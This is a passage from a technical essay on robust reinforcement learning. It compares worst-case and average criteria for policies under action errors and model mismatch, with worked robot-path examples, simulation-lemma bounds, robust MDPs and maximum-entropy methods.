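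Formally, every strategy must have positive probability, and no suboptimal strategy may have probability above ε. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of some sequence of such trembling strategies as ε shrinks to zero. This is quite different from a worst case because the equilibrium only has to hold up under one pattern of mistakes, which can be chosen favorably, while W allows for every error within the radius. Because the mistakes vanish in the limit, each player's expected payoff returns to its value without mistakes. So although Selten's test can separate two strategies with the same nominal payoff, it cannot estimate how much a real machine will lose.

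The bottom row of the table shows that the incumbent's best plan depends on which mistakes are likely. Suppose the firm means to stay out, but enters by mistake 1 per cent of the time and harms itself 3 per cent of the time. These mistakes add 0.02 to the incumbent's average payoff if it yields and 0.03 if it fights, so fighting is best and the old equilibrium counts as perfect again. As Weibull explains, Roger Myerson responded in 1978 by requiring more harmful mistakes to be much rarer than less harmful ones. When the incumbent fights, the firm loses 1 by entering and 5 by harming itself. Under Myerson's rule, self-harm must therefore be much rarer than entry, which makes yielding the better plan again.

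Using W amounts to assuming the opposite of Myerson's rule, since W counts only the error within the radius that lowers the return most. Myerson's rule is plausible for people, who tend to take more care when more is at stake, and for robots whose software checks dangerous commands twice. It is less plausible for a worn gear, which is as likely to slip beside a cliff as on open ground.

Game theorists also disagree about whether players should allow for their own future mistakes or only for other people's. In a variant called quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player considers only the mistakes of others. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find this odd, and ask why a player should risk a later mistake when she could secure her preferred payoff at once. For example, suppose a player can take 10 now, or wait and then choose between 10 and 0. Both plans have a nominal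 return of 10, but if she chooses wrongly 1 per cent of the time, waiting returns only 9.9 on average. Blume and Meier's objection seems right for a policy that an imperfect machine will carry out, because the designer has to allow for the machine's own future mistakes.

### Two models of disturbed actions

Tessler and colleagues build an objective for reinforcement learning on each of their two neighbourhoods, takeovers and blended actions. The designer chooses π, an opponent then chooses the second policy π̄, and the score of π is

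min over π̄ of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here α is the chance that the opponent takes over at each step or, under blending, the opponent's share of every action. The opponent may use any policy, so α serves as the radius. The designer looks for the policy with the highest score.

Against takeovers, the best policy needs no randomness, and the equation for the value of a state shows why. Let v(s) be the expected return from state s when both sides play as well as they can, and let q(s, a) be the reward for action a plus γ times the average v of the next state. Then

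v(s) = (1 − α) · max q(s, a) + α · min q(s, b)

with the maximum over the designer's action a and the minimum over the opponent's action b. The two choices appear in separate terms, so the designer can simply take the action with the highest q. That action may still differ from the ordinary best one, because v already includes the harm from later takeovers.

Blending makes the reward depend on both actions together, so randomness can help. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the action carried out. At α = 0.1, a policy that always chooses 1 earns only 0.64 per step, because the opponent chooses −1 and the machine carries out 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A policy that tosses a coin between 1 and −1 earns at least 0.81 on average, because the opponent can't predict which it will choose. The opponent's best choice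 is then 0, so the machine carries out ±0.9 and the reward is 0.81.

Tessler and colleagues tested both models in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on tasks such as making a one-legged robot hop. They took DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and added a second neural network as the opponent. Neither network randomised its actions, so the search in the blending model excluded policies that might have been better. They tuned the settings on the hopping task, trying five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, several ratios of policy updates to opponent updates, and three ways of exploring. They trained each configuration from five random seeds and tested it over 100 runs with no opponent, on robots whose masses differed from those in training. For takeovers, an α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. For blending, they found no clear pattern, and small changes to the settings could change performance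 radically.

They then fixed α at 0.1 for both models and moved on to other tasks. These are fairer tests because nobody had tuned the settings on them. In one set of tests, a random action replaced the chosen one with some probability. On most tasks, the policies from both models outperformed ordinary DDPG, even without any disturbance. Training against takeovers clearly failed on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where it gave worse results than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings chosen for the hopper may not have suited this task, or that an opponent with α = 0.1 was too strong for the policy to learn to balance at all.

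The gains without disturbance are surprising because no policy can have a higher nominal return than the best nominal policy, so ordinary training had not found that policy. Tessler and colleagues suggest that action robustness acts as regularisation, but the opponent also changed the data from which the policy learned. On the hopper, training against takeovers beat the baseline even without the random noise that normally makes a robot try new actions, so the opponent's interference was apparently enough to make it explore. In a further test, the policy still learned to maximise the robust score but collected its data without interference. The gain remained for blending but disappeared for takeovers, which also needed the interference during data collection. At least part of the gain therefore came from better training, and that part is little evidence for or against the robust score as an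 estimate of deployed return.

### How much can occasional mistakes cost?

The takeover model allows a bound on the loss that requires no search for the worst opponent. Let V(s) be the expected return of π from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a once and following π afterwards. The advantage of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is negative if a is worse than what π would have done. The performance difference lemma says that for any two policies

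J(π̃) − J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) ]

where the states and actions come from runs of π̃, while Q and V belong to π. To prove it, replace Q(sₜ, aₜ) with rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), which has the same average. In the discounted sum, each +γV(sₜ₊₁) cancels the −V(sₜ₊₁) of the next step. This leaves the total discounted reward minus V(s₀), and the averages of those two terms are J(π̃) and J(π).

Now let π̃ follow π except for a deviation with probability α at each step, and let A be the largest one-step disadvantage of a deviation, meaning the largest value of V − Q. When the machine follows π, the average advantage is zero. When it deviates, the advantage is at worst −A. Each step therefore contributes at least −αA before discounting, and

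J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ αA · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = αA/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and A = 5, the loss is at most 0.01 × 5/0.01 = 5. The discount weights add up to 100, so a 1 per cent chance of deviating at each step amounts to one undiscounted deviation per run, which lowers the return by at most 5.

Mistakes may compound, since a robot that has stumbled is easier to knock over. The lemma allows for this by counting the loss from each deviation in the state where it happens. But A must then cover every state the disturbed robot can reach, including states that π alone would never visit.

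The timing of the deviations matters only through their probabilities. If the machine deviates at step t with probability pₜ, the average loss is at most A times the sum of γᵗpₜ. Suppose one machine in a hundred is broken and deviates at every step, while the others never do. Then pₜ is always 0.01, and the average loss is again at most 5, although the broken machine may lose 500. If errors instead become more frequent, with pₜ starting at zero and rising by 0.0001 at each step, the same formula gives a bound of about 4.95.

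Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, apply the lemma to deliberate deviations. Their filter alters the actions of a learned parking policy to keep a simulated car away from obstacles. They bound the change in return by

2γεD/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest advantage in absolute size and D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. A takeover with probability α changes no such probability by more than α. With D = 0.01 and ε = 5, their formula gives 990, against 5 from the direct argument, mainly because of the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). Both are valid upper limits here, but only the smaller one would be of much use to a designer. A deviation can also be an improvement. In one of their examples, the unfiltered policy crashed and the filtered one reached a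 parking place.

Even the smaller bound can be uninformative when the machine cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, so its nominal return at γ = 0.99 is 100. If any wrong action makes it fall and earn nothing from then on, A is 100. At α = 0.01 the bound allows a loss of 100, the entire nominal return, but the actual return is 0.99/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. The bound is too pessimistic because it counts mistakes made after the robot has fallen, when they no longer make any difference.

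At these values of α and γ, the guaranteed return is J − A. A policy with a nominal return of 80 and an A of 50 has a guarantee of 30, while one with a nominal return of 76 and an A of 5 has a guarantee of 71. A designer who expects takeovers has a reason to prefer the second policy, but should first check which states make the first policy's A so large, because one state where a mistake is ruinous is enough to make A large even if the robot almost never goes there.

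## When can a change in the world be treated as a change of policy?

The lower bound W allows for mistakes by the machine but assumes the model is right. In many simulator failures, the machine carries out its commands but the world responds differently from the model. Sometimes the two kinds of error have the same effect. If the 8:10 bus runs ten minutes late, the commuter reaches the station at the same time as if she had missed it and caught a punctual 8:20. A score that allows for missed buses therefore also allows for late ones. It doesn't allow for a closed road, because under the timetable neither boarding nor waiting can leave her stranded halfway.

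### The mixture condition

Write P(s′|s, a) for the modelled probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and P* for the real probability. Suppose that there are weights K(a′|s, a), which are never negative and add up to 1 over a′, such that

P*(s′|s, a) = Σ K(a′|s, a) · P(s′|s, a′)

with the sum taken over a′. In words, the real effect of an action is what the model would predict if the machine sometimes swapped that action for another. Suppose also that the real reward for a is the same mixture of modelled rewards.

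Now run π in the world. The probability of moving from s to s′ is

Σ π(a|s) · P*(s′|s, a) = Σ πK(a′|s) · P(s′|s, a′)

where πK(a′|s) = Σ π(a|s) · K(a′|s, a). The right-hand side is the probability of the same move when a machine runs the mixed policy πK in the model. The rewards match in the same way, so

deployed return of π = J(πK)

If πK lies in the neighbourhood of π, W is a lower bound on the deployed return even though the model is wrong.

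This bound follows from the definitions above and is not a published theorem, but the equation it starts from is well known in robotics. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) use it to correct simulators in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*. They place a learned K between the policy and the simulator so that the simulator responds to each command as the target system would. Their theory assumes that some K reproduces the target dynamics exactly, and their method fits K to data from the target system. W needs no such data because it allows for every K that keeps πK within the radius, but the designer must then choose the radius without that data.

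The condition on rewards holds if they depend only on the states the machine passes through. It can fail if the reward also depends on the command. For example, a robot that slips sideways may be penalized for the energy of the step it attempted, which may differ from the energy of a sideways step. A mismatch of at most ε per step weakens the bound by at most ε/(1 − γ).

The condition on transitions is more demanding. Suppose that in some state of the model, "left" leads to A with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3, and "right" does the reverse. Mixtures of the two can give A only probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. No K exists if the real probability of reaching A is 0.8, or if the real robot sometimes ends up in a third state, C.

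Even when K exists, πK may be too far from π to be in the neighbourhood. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, describe a toy problem with two actions whose effects are swapped relative to the simulator. The K that swaps the actions reproduces this perfectly, but it turns a policy that always chooses the first action into one that always chooses the second, and no small neighbourhood contains both.

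For slips, the required radius is α if K leaves every action unchanged with probability at least 1 − α. In that case, πK gives each action at least 1 − α times the probability that π gives it. The rest of πK is some other policy that acts with probability α, so πK belongs to the takeover neighbourhood of Tessler and colleagues. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses W under another name and notes that the takeover set is closely related to sets based on total variation distance. For a policy without randomness, the two sets are identical. A KL neighbourhood of such a policy contains only the policy itself, so it covers no slips. A ball in weight space also excludes random slips if the network always outputs a single action, because no choice of weights makes that output random.

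Steady changes can also satisfy the condition. If force alone determines acceleration, a machine that is 10 per cent heavier than modelled accelerates as the modelled one would at 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, of the commanded force, so K scales every command down by about 9 per cent. If commands run from −1 to 1, a blended neighbourhood with α = 0.1 contains the result, because the opponent can turn a command a into anything between 0.9a − 0.1 and 0.9a + 0.1. No K exists for a machine that is lighter than modelled, because at full command it accelerates faster than the modelled machine can. A gust against a walking robot's torso usually has no equivalent either, since the motors act only on the joints. Tessler and colleagues consider it an advantage that their models require only the number α, but acknowledge that the models therefore cannot handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

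### When the mixture is only approximate

Suppose that, for every state and action, the real next-state probabilities are within total variation distance η of a mixture that satisfies the condition. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and R. The bound then becomes

deployed return ≥ W(π) − γηR/(1 − γ)²

The extra term comes from the simulation lemma, which limits how much a policy's return can differ between two MDPs with similar transitions. Let V(s) be the expected return of π in the world from state s, which lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Replacing the mixture's next-state probabilities with the real ones moves at most η of the probability, so it changes the average of V by at most ηR/(1 − γ). This change is discounted by γ because V is the return from the next step onward. An error of this size can arise at every step, and the steps' discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The extra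 term is the product of ηR/(1 − γ), γ and 1/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, returns lie between 0 and 100. An η of 0.001 weakens the bound by 9.9, but an η of 0.01 weakens it by 99, which leaves almost nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to double counting. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share η of the probability at each step, so after 200 steps at η = 0.01 it has misplaced 200 per cent. In fact, the two processes still share at least (1 − η)ᵗ of their probability after t steps. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most R(1 − (1 − η)ᵗ), and the discounted sum of these differences is

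γηR / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γη))

At η = 0.01 this is about 50 instead of 99, and at η = 0.001 it is 9.0 instead of 9.9.

Lobel and Parr also prove that this formula is the best possible without further assumptions. Their example uses two MDPs. In the first, the agent stays in a state with reward 1 forever. In the second, each step has probability η of moving the agent to a state with zero reward and no exit. The second MDP is essentially the robot that falls and cannot get up, which actually loses about half its return.

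A low average error does not guarantee a small η. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which an optimised policy may learn to visit repeatedly. Errors in states that a policy never visits don't matter for that policy. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* gives a version of the lemma that weights the error in each state by how often the policy visits it. The correction therefore differs between policies, and subtracting it can change which policy ranks first.

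The designer can build the correction into the score. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), a method for learning from recorded data without further trials, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong. The penalised return is a lower bound on the real one if the penalties are based on valid bounds on the model's error. The same step works for W. If the designer can bound the distance from the nearest mixture by some u(s) in each state, then subtracting γu(s)R/(1 − γ) from every reward before searching the neighbourhood gives a valid lower bound. (This is again a derivation. The penalised return of πK is at most the deployed return of π, and the worst neighbour's penalised return is no higher than that of πK.) In practice, *MOPO* estimates the error from the variance that its learned models predict, which is a heuristic without a guarantee. A designer with a hand-built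 simulator and no real data to compare it against has even less to base u on.

### The edge path and the detour

A robot can reach its goal along the edge of a drop or by a detour away from it. The edge path takes 4 steps and the detour takes 8, with a penalty of 1 per step. A fall ends the run and adds 100 to the penalty for the path. At each step, the robot has two actions in the model, straight on and sideways. A sideways step is a fall on the edge path, but on the detour it only brushes a wall and adds no extra penalty. The robot always does what it attempts in the model, but in the world each attempt to go straight on has a probability p of turning into a sideways step. The robot chooses its path without error before it sets off, and there is no discounting.

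The mixture condition holds exactly, since a slip has the effect of a modelled action. The deployed returns are

edge path: −4 − 100 · (1 − (1 − p)⁴)

detour: −8

These are equal when (1 − p)⁴ = 0.96, which gives a p of about 1.02 per cent.

| Chance of a slip at each step | Edge path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 0.5% | −5.99 | −8 |
| 1% | −7.94 | −8 |
| 2% | −11.76 | −8 |
| 5% | −22.55 | −8 |

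The same table gives W for takeovers, with α in place of p, because the worst second policy always steps sideways. If α equals the true slip rate, W is exactly right for both paths. If the designer chooses the path by W with α set to 2 per cent, but the true rate is 0.5 per cent, the robot takes the detour and loses about 2 per run. If the true rate is 2 per cent and the designer relies on the nominal return instead, the robot takes the edge path and loses 3.76.

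Desai and colleagues tested a similar problem, in which a robot in a grid world must get round a cliff. The robot never slipped in their simulator, but in their "real" world it sometimes moved in a random direction. They compared two ways of learning K from data. The older method predicts only the most likely result of each action, so it misses occasional slips, and its policy always took the short, dangerous path. The newer method learns the whole distribution of results, and its policy earned more at every slip rate except the two extremes, where the methods tied. They then tested both methods on a real humanoid robot walking over turf with foam packing underneath. After two rounds of fitting, the robot fell in all ten trials with the older method's policy and in one with the newer method's. These experiments show why a neighbourhood should include random deviations as well as steady ones,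 though they do not test W.

Suppose that one board on the detour is rotten and gives way on 10 per cent of crossings, and each fall also lowers the return by 100. No action in the model makes the agent fall through the board, so no K can reproduce this. The detour's real return is −8 − 0.1 × 100 = −18, but its W is still −8 at every radius, even α = 1, because every policy in the model crosses the board safely. With slips at 2 per cent and a matching α, W ranks the detour above the edge path, although the detour's real return is −18 and the edge path's is −11.76. The nominal return ranks them correctly here, but only by luck. Widening the radius as a precaution makes the error worse, because it lowers the edge path's score and leaves the detour's unchanged.

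The correction from the simulation lemma would fix the error. The board puts one step at a distance of 0.1 from any modelled mixture, and the outcome of that step makes a difference of 100, so the detour's bound should drop by 10, exactly the size of the loss. But a designer would already need to know about the board to apply this correction.

### Varying the dynamics directly

A robust MDP allows for errors in the dynamics without expressing them as changes of action. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy that achieves

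max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes the uncertainty set as every transition law that is plausible given the data. It describes the problem as a game in which the designer first chooses a policy and an adversary, often called Nature, then chooses the dynamics.

Suppose that Nature may move up to 2 per cent of the probability at each step to any outcome, including a fall. The edge path's worst return is still −11.76. The detour's is

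−8 − 100 · (1 − 0.98⁸) ≈ −22.92

because the floor may now give way at any of its eight steps. The robust MDP therefore chooses the edge path, which is the better one if the board is rotten. However, it would make the same choice if every board were sound, and then it would lose 3.76 per run. A designer who had inspected the floor could set separate limits, such as 2 per cent for each step on the edge, 10 per cent for the suspicious board and zero for the others. The worst returns would then be −11.76 and −18, the same as the real ones.

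If rewards depend only on states, W for takeovers is the solution to a robust MDP. For each action, the uncertainty set contains mixtures of that action's modelled effect with the effects of other modelled actions, which have a total weight of at most α. A total variation ball of radius α contains this set and more, so the worst return over the ball is never higher than W. The ball can cover hazards that W misses, but it also includes many that do not exist.

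The separate limits for each step are an example of a rectangular uncertainty set. In such a set, as *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, what Nature does after one state and action never restricts what it can do after another. This makes it possible to solve the problem one step at a time, using

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p of Σ p(s′) · v(s′) ]

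where p ranges over the next-state probabilities allowed after a in s. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) credits this method to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

Without rectangularity, the computation can become intractable, as *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) explains. For rectangular sets with a simple enough shape, the time needed to find a robust policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For general sets, even finding the worst return of one fixed policy is strongly NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP.

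But rectangular sets can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a path has two exposed stretches, and a west wind causes a loss of 10 on the first and an east wind a loss of 10 on the second. The wind's direction is unknown but stays the same all day, so the worst possible loss is 10. A rectangular set allows the wind to change direction between the stretches, which raises the worst loss to 20, and a designer who relies on it would accept a loss of 15 on a sheltered route. Li and colleagues note that the smallest uncertainty sets that can be justified statistically are often not rectangular. Applying the step-by-step method to such a set amounts to enlarging it until it is rectangular, and the resulting policy may perform poorly on new data.

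Solving a robust MDP also takes more computation than solving an ordinary one. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* compares the robust approach with a faster one that subtracts a penalty proportional to the model's error from each reward. The faster method solves an ordinary MDP, in time that grows with the square of the number of states, while the robust method's time grows slightly faster than the cube. Both methods give valid lower bounds, but the robust score is never lower than the penalised one. The penalty assumes that every modelling error loses as much as the best conceivable state is worth, whereas the robust method calculates the loss that is possible given the states in the model.

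A method from 2026 replaces the search over dynamics with a search for a single number. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, limit the KL divergence between the real and modelled next-state probabilities to ε for each state and action. The lowest average of V that this allows is

max over λ > 0 of ( −λ · log E[ exp(−V(s′)/λ) ] − λε )

where the average is over the modelled next states. Nature's best reply has the same form as the worst neighbour in a KL ball of policies, with next states in place of actions. Solving for λ at every step would be slow, so Kim and Sreenath train a second network to predict it.

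The limit ε matters a great deal. If the model gives a fall a probability of 1 per cent, a limit of about 0.041 allows that probability to rise to 5 per cent. A cruder method would draw 20 possible next states, for example, and assume that the worst one occurs. Kim and Sreenath point out that this corresponds to a divergence of log 20, or about 3.0, far more than most limits permit.

If the model gives a fall zero probability, Nature can't cause one under any finite limit. So this robust MDP can't account for the rotten board any more than W can. In a simulator without randomness, Nature can't change anything. Kim and Sreenath address this by using a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and giving more weight to those in which the policy does badly. They report that their method outperforms earlier robust ones, including on dynamics outside the training range. But the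 collection would still have to include a simulator with a rotten board. As Dann and colleagues observe, robust methods often need the designer to know the uncertainty set in advance, and it isn't available when the model is learned from data.

### What maximum-entropy policies withstand

Some policies may tolerate changed dynamics even though nobody specified an uncertainty set. To encourage random actions, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy in the current state, Σ π(a) · log(1/π(a)), to the reward at each step. A policy trained this way tends to use several routes to its goal, so if something blocks one, the others may still work.

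Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Let r be a reward that is always positive, let runs last T steps, and write H(s′) for the entropy of the next state. Define a modified reward

r̄ = (1/T) · log r + H(s′)

The theorem concerns the return including the entropy bonus. Over a certain set of dynamics, the worst such return under r is at least

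T · exp( return under r̄ in the original dynamics, including the bonus )

A designer can therefore raise a lower bound on the worst case with ordinary maximum-entropy training on r̄, without an adversary. A corollary gives the same bound for the return without the bonus, over a set of altered rewards as well as altered dynamics.

The set contains the dynamics P̃ that satisfy

E[ Σ log( Σ P(s′|s, a′) / P̃(s′|s, a′) ) ] ≤ ε

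The outer sum is over the steps of a run, the inner one is over all actions a′ and next states s′, and the average is over runs of the policy in the original dynamics. The left-hand side is large if the new dynamics make a previously common transition rare. An outcome that is impossible under the model has P = 0 and adds nothing to the inner sum. Unlike a KL ball around the model, this set can therefore contain new hazards such as the rotten board, as long as the old outcomes remain likely enough. Because the limit is on the average total over a run, Nature can also use all of it on large changes in a few states.

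For discrete actions, ε is at least the total entropy of the policy's choices over a run, so a more random policy has a guarantee over a larger set of dynamics. This makes the bound awkward for comparing policies, because each policy's worst case is over a different set. Eysenbach and Levine also analyze a case with continuous states, where the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus normally distributed noise. The altered dynamics have wider noise and an average next state shifted by β. The shift is allowed if β²/2 plus a constant is within the limit for one step, so doubling the shift quadruples the amount needed beyond the constant.

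The logarithm in r̄ can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy earns 10 at every step and another alternates between 1 and 25. Training on r would favour the second policy, because its average reward is 13. Leaving the entropy terms aside, the bound is T times the geometric mean of the rewards, which is 10 for the first policy and only 5 for the second, so training on r̄ would favour the first. Eysenbach and Levine stress that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it is trained on. Computing the other term in r̄, H(s′), is a practical obstacle because it requires a good model of the randomness in the world, but the term drops out if the noise is the same everywhere.

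In one experiment, a simulated robot had to put a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither worked at larger displacements. In another experiment, the robot pushed a puck that moved unexpectedly partway through the run. Only the policy with the largest weight on the entropy bonus coped with the bigger movements. That weight acts much like a radius, and someone still has to choose it.

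The edge path and the detour illustrate the effect of the bonus, although the theorem does not apply to them directly because their rewards are negative. On the detour both actions are harmless, so the robot can choose between them at random and collect a bonus of log 2 at each of the eight steps, about 5.5 in total. On the edge path it must almost always go straight on, so it collects almost no bonus. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the detour scores −8 + 5.5 = −2.5 and the edge path scores −4. Training therefore picks the detour, even though the model contains no slips. It would also pick the detour with the rotten board, because the bonus depends on how many actions are harmless in the model.

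The bonus also depends on how the designer lists the actions. At a weight of 0.6, the edge path ranks first because the detour's bonus is only 3.3. If the designer splits "sideways" into "left" and "right" without changing what the actions do, the detour's bonus rises to 5.3 and the detour ranks first. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that the bonus can steer training towards inferior policies in complex control problems. It cites several robotics studies in which SAC, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, found worse solutions than PPO.

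## Should one take the worst neighbour or the average one?

If a designer knows how often each implementation error occurs, the expected deployed return is an average over those errors, while W is only a lower limit on it. The neighbourhood average is

A(π) = E[ J(π′) ]

where π′ is the policy that the machine carries out and the errors follow a stated distribution. If that distribution is the true one and the model is otherwise right, A(π) equals the deployed return exactly.

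The worst-case return W and the average return can rank policies differently. On the dial with two peaks, suppose the machine is equally likely to land anywhere within 0.1 of its target. The average return is then 8.0 at the narrow peak and 7.9 at the broad one, so the narrow peak is slightly better on average, but its W is only 6.0, compared with 7.8 for the broad peak. For a small radius ρ, the averages are 10 − 20ρ and 8 − ρ, so the narrow peak has the higher average until ρ = 2/19, or about 0.105. The broad peak has the higher W once ρ exceeds about 0.053, so the two criteria favour different peaks at every radius between these values. At 0.06, a designer who chooses by W gets 7.94 on average instead of 8.80.

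### Many parameters

The gap between W and the average is much larger for a neural-network policy than for the dial, because the policy may have thousands or millions of parameters and the dial has only one.

Suppose the return is linear in the d parameters near some policy. An error of length ρ lowers the return most when it points directly downhill, by ρ times the steepness of the slope. An error in a random direction lowers it by u times that amount, where u is the component of a random unit vector along the downhill direction. The squares of the vector's d components add up to 1 and have equal means, so u² averages 1/d. The typical (root-mean-square) change is therefore 1/√d of the worst one, or 1 per cent for d = 10,000. Gains and losses of the same size are equally likely, so the average return equals the nominal return.

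The worst-case return W is closer than the nominal return to the deployed return only if the real loss is more than half the modelled worst-case loss. Where the return slopes linearly, a random error of length ρ causes a loss that large about 6 per cent of the time in 10 dimensions, and about once in 20 million times in 100 dimensions.

A smaller radius doesn't solve the problem if W must remain a valid bound. Suppose a chip stores 10,000 weights, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.001. The combined error has a length of about 0.1, so the ball needs at least that radius to contain it. If the return has a slope of 50 at the nominal policy, W is 5 below the nominal return, while the actual change in return has a standard deviation of 0.05.

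Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard found the same factor in a related problem, image classification, in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). To change the label a classifier gives an image, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the most damaging noise, provided the boundary between the two labels is not too curved. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports a gap of that order for deep networks on the ImageNet image collection.

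Fawzi and colleagues also studied noise that is partly random and partly worst-case. They chose m directions at random and then looked for the worst noise within them. That noise has to be √(d/m) times as large as the worst noise overall to have the same effect. For return on a slope, this means that the worst error within m random directions does √(m/d) of the maximum damage. With d = 10,000 and m = 100, so that errors are limited to 1 per cent of the directions, that is 10 per cent. This is ten times the damage of a purely random error, but W still overstates it tenfold.

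The slope disappears at a peak, where curvature determines the loss. If λᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and εᵢ is the error in that direction, the loss is approximately

½ · (λ₁ε₁² + λ₂ε₂² + … )

The worst error of length ρ lies entirely in the most curved direction and reduces the return by ½ρ² times the largest curvature. A random error of the same length spreads evenly over all directions on average, so its average reduction is ½ρ² times the mean curvature.

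The worst-case and average returns over nearby policies can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose two policies with 10,000 parameters have the same nominal return. The first has a curvature of 20 in one direction and none in the others, and the second has a curvature of 0.02 in every direction. At ρ = 1, the worst-case losses are 10 for the first and 0.01 for the second, but the average losses are 0.001 and 0.01. W is therefore much higher for the second policy, although random errors reduce its return ten times as much on average.

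Real networks look more like the policy with a single curved direction. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) measured the curvature of PPO's training losses on two simulated control tasks. The curvature was large in a few directions and close to zero in most others. These losses differ from the return, but if the return has a similar shape, W depends on a few directions in which random errors barely move the policy.

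Researchers who train classifiers face the same choice between the two kinds of curvature. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to lower the worst training loss within a ball around the weights. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, point out that the theory behind SAM bounds the error on new data using the average loss in the ball. It uses the worst loss only as an upper bound on that average, which makes the guarantee looser. They also prove that, for small radii and learning rates, SAM reduces the largest curvature if each update uses all the training data, but the mean curvature if each update uses a single example. However, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) describes worst-case perturbations, together with small batches of examples, as essential to SAM's benefit. Searching for the worst case can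 therefore help training even where the average is the better estimate of performance.

### When errors are not random

The factor of √d applies only when the direction of the error is unrelated to the slope, but many physical errors have a common cause. A low battery weakens every motor at once, and a policy that needs full power from all of them may lose far more than it would from 20 unrelated faults. On a slope, the loss is the worst-case loss multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the error and the downhill direction. If that angle is below 60 degrees, W is the better estimate, however many parameters there are.

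A designer who knows the random part of the error but not the systematic part can average over one and take the worst case over the other. Suppose the dial lands uniformly within 0.1 of its target, but the target is itself shifted by an unknown constant of up to b. The lowest average return over the possible shifts is

narrow peak: 8 − 200b²

broad peak: 7.9 − 10b²

The narrow peak ranks first if b is below about 0.023 and second if b is higher. The worst case can still determine which policy ranks first, but it now applies only to the part of the error whose distribution is unknown.

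A designer who worries that failure may do serious harm can include that harm in the return instead of changing the criterion. Under uniform errors, the narrow peak returns less than 7 on a quarter of runs, and the broad peak never does. If each such run causes a further loss of c, the narrow peak's average is 8 − c/4, and any c above 0.4 makes the broad peak better. The average therefore accounts for rare disasters as long as the return includes the losses they cause. W is useful when the designer cannot put a number on the loss, or must guarantee that no run will fall below some level. Because W is a minimum of expected returns, it supports that guarantee only if the returns J are themselves certain.

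The most serious reply is that the distribution of errors may be unknown. A Bayesian would answer that the designer can still assign probabilities to the possible distributions and average over them. For example, a designer who thinks the dial's radius of error is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.17 can average the two cases, which gives 7.8 for the narrow peak and 7.89 for the broad one. Decision theorists have long debated whether a rational person must always be able to supply such probabilities.

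### Maxmin expected utility

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays 1 if the player names the colour of the ball drawn. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify this, because either red or black must have a probability of at least a half.

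Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, describe a decision-maker for whom this preference is consistent. In place of one probability distribution, the decision-maker has a set C of them, and values an option f at

min over P in C of E[ u(f) ], with the average taken under P

where u measures how good each outcome is. If C contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour from the second urn is worth 0.3, and a bet on the first urn is worth 0.5.

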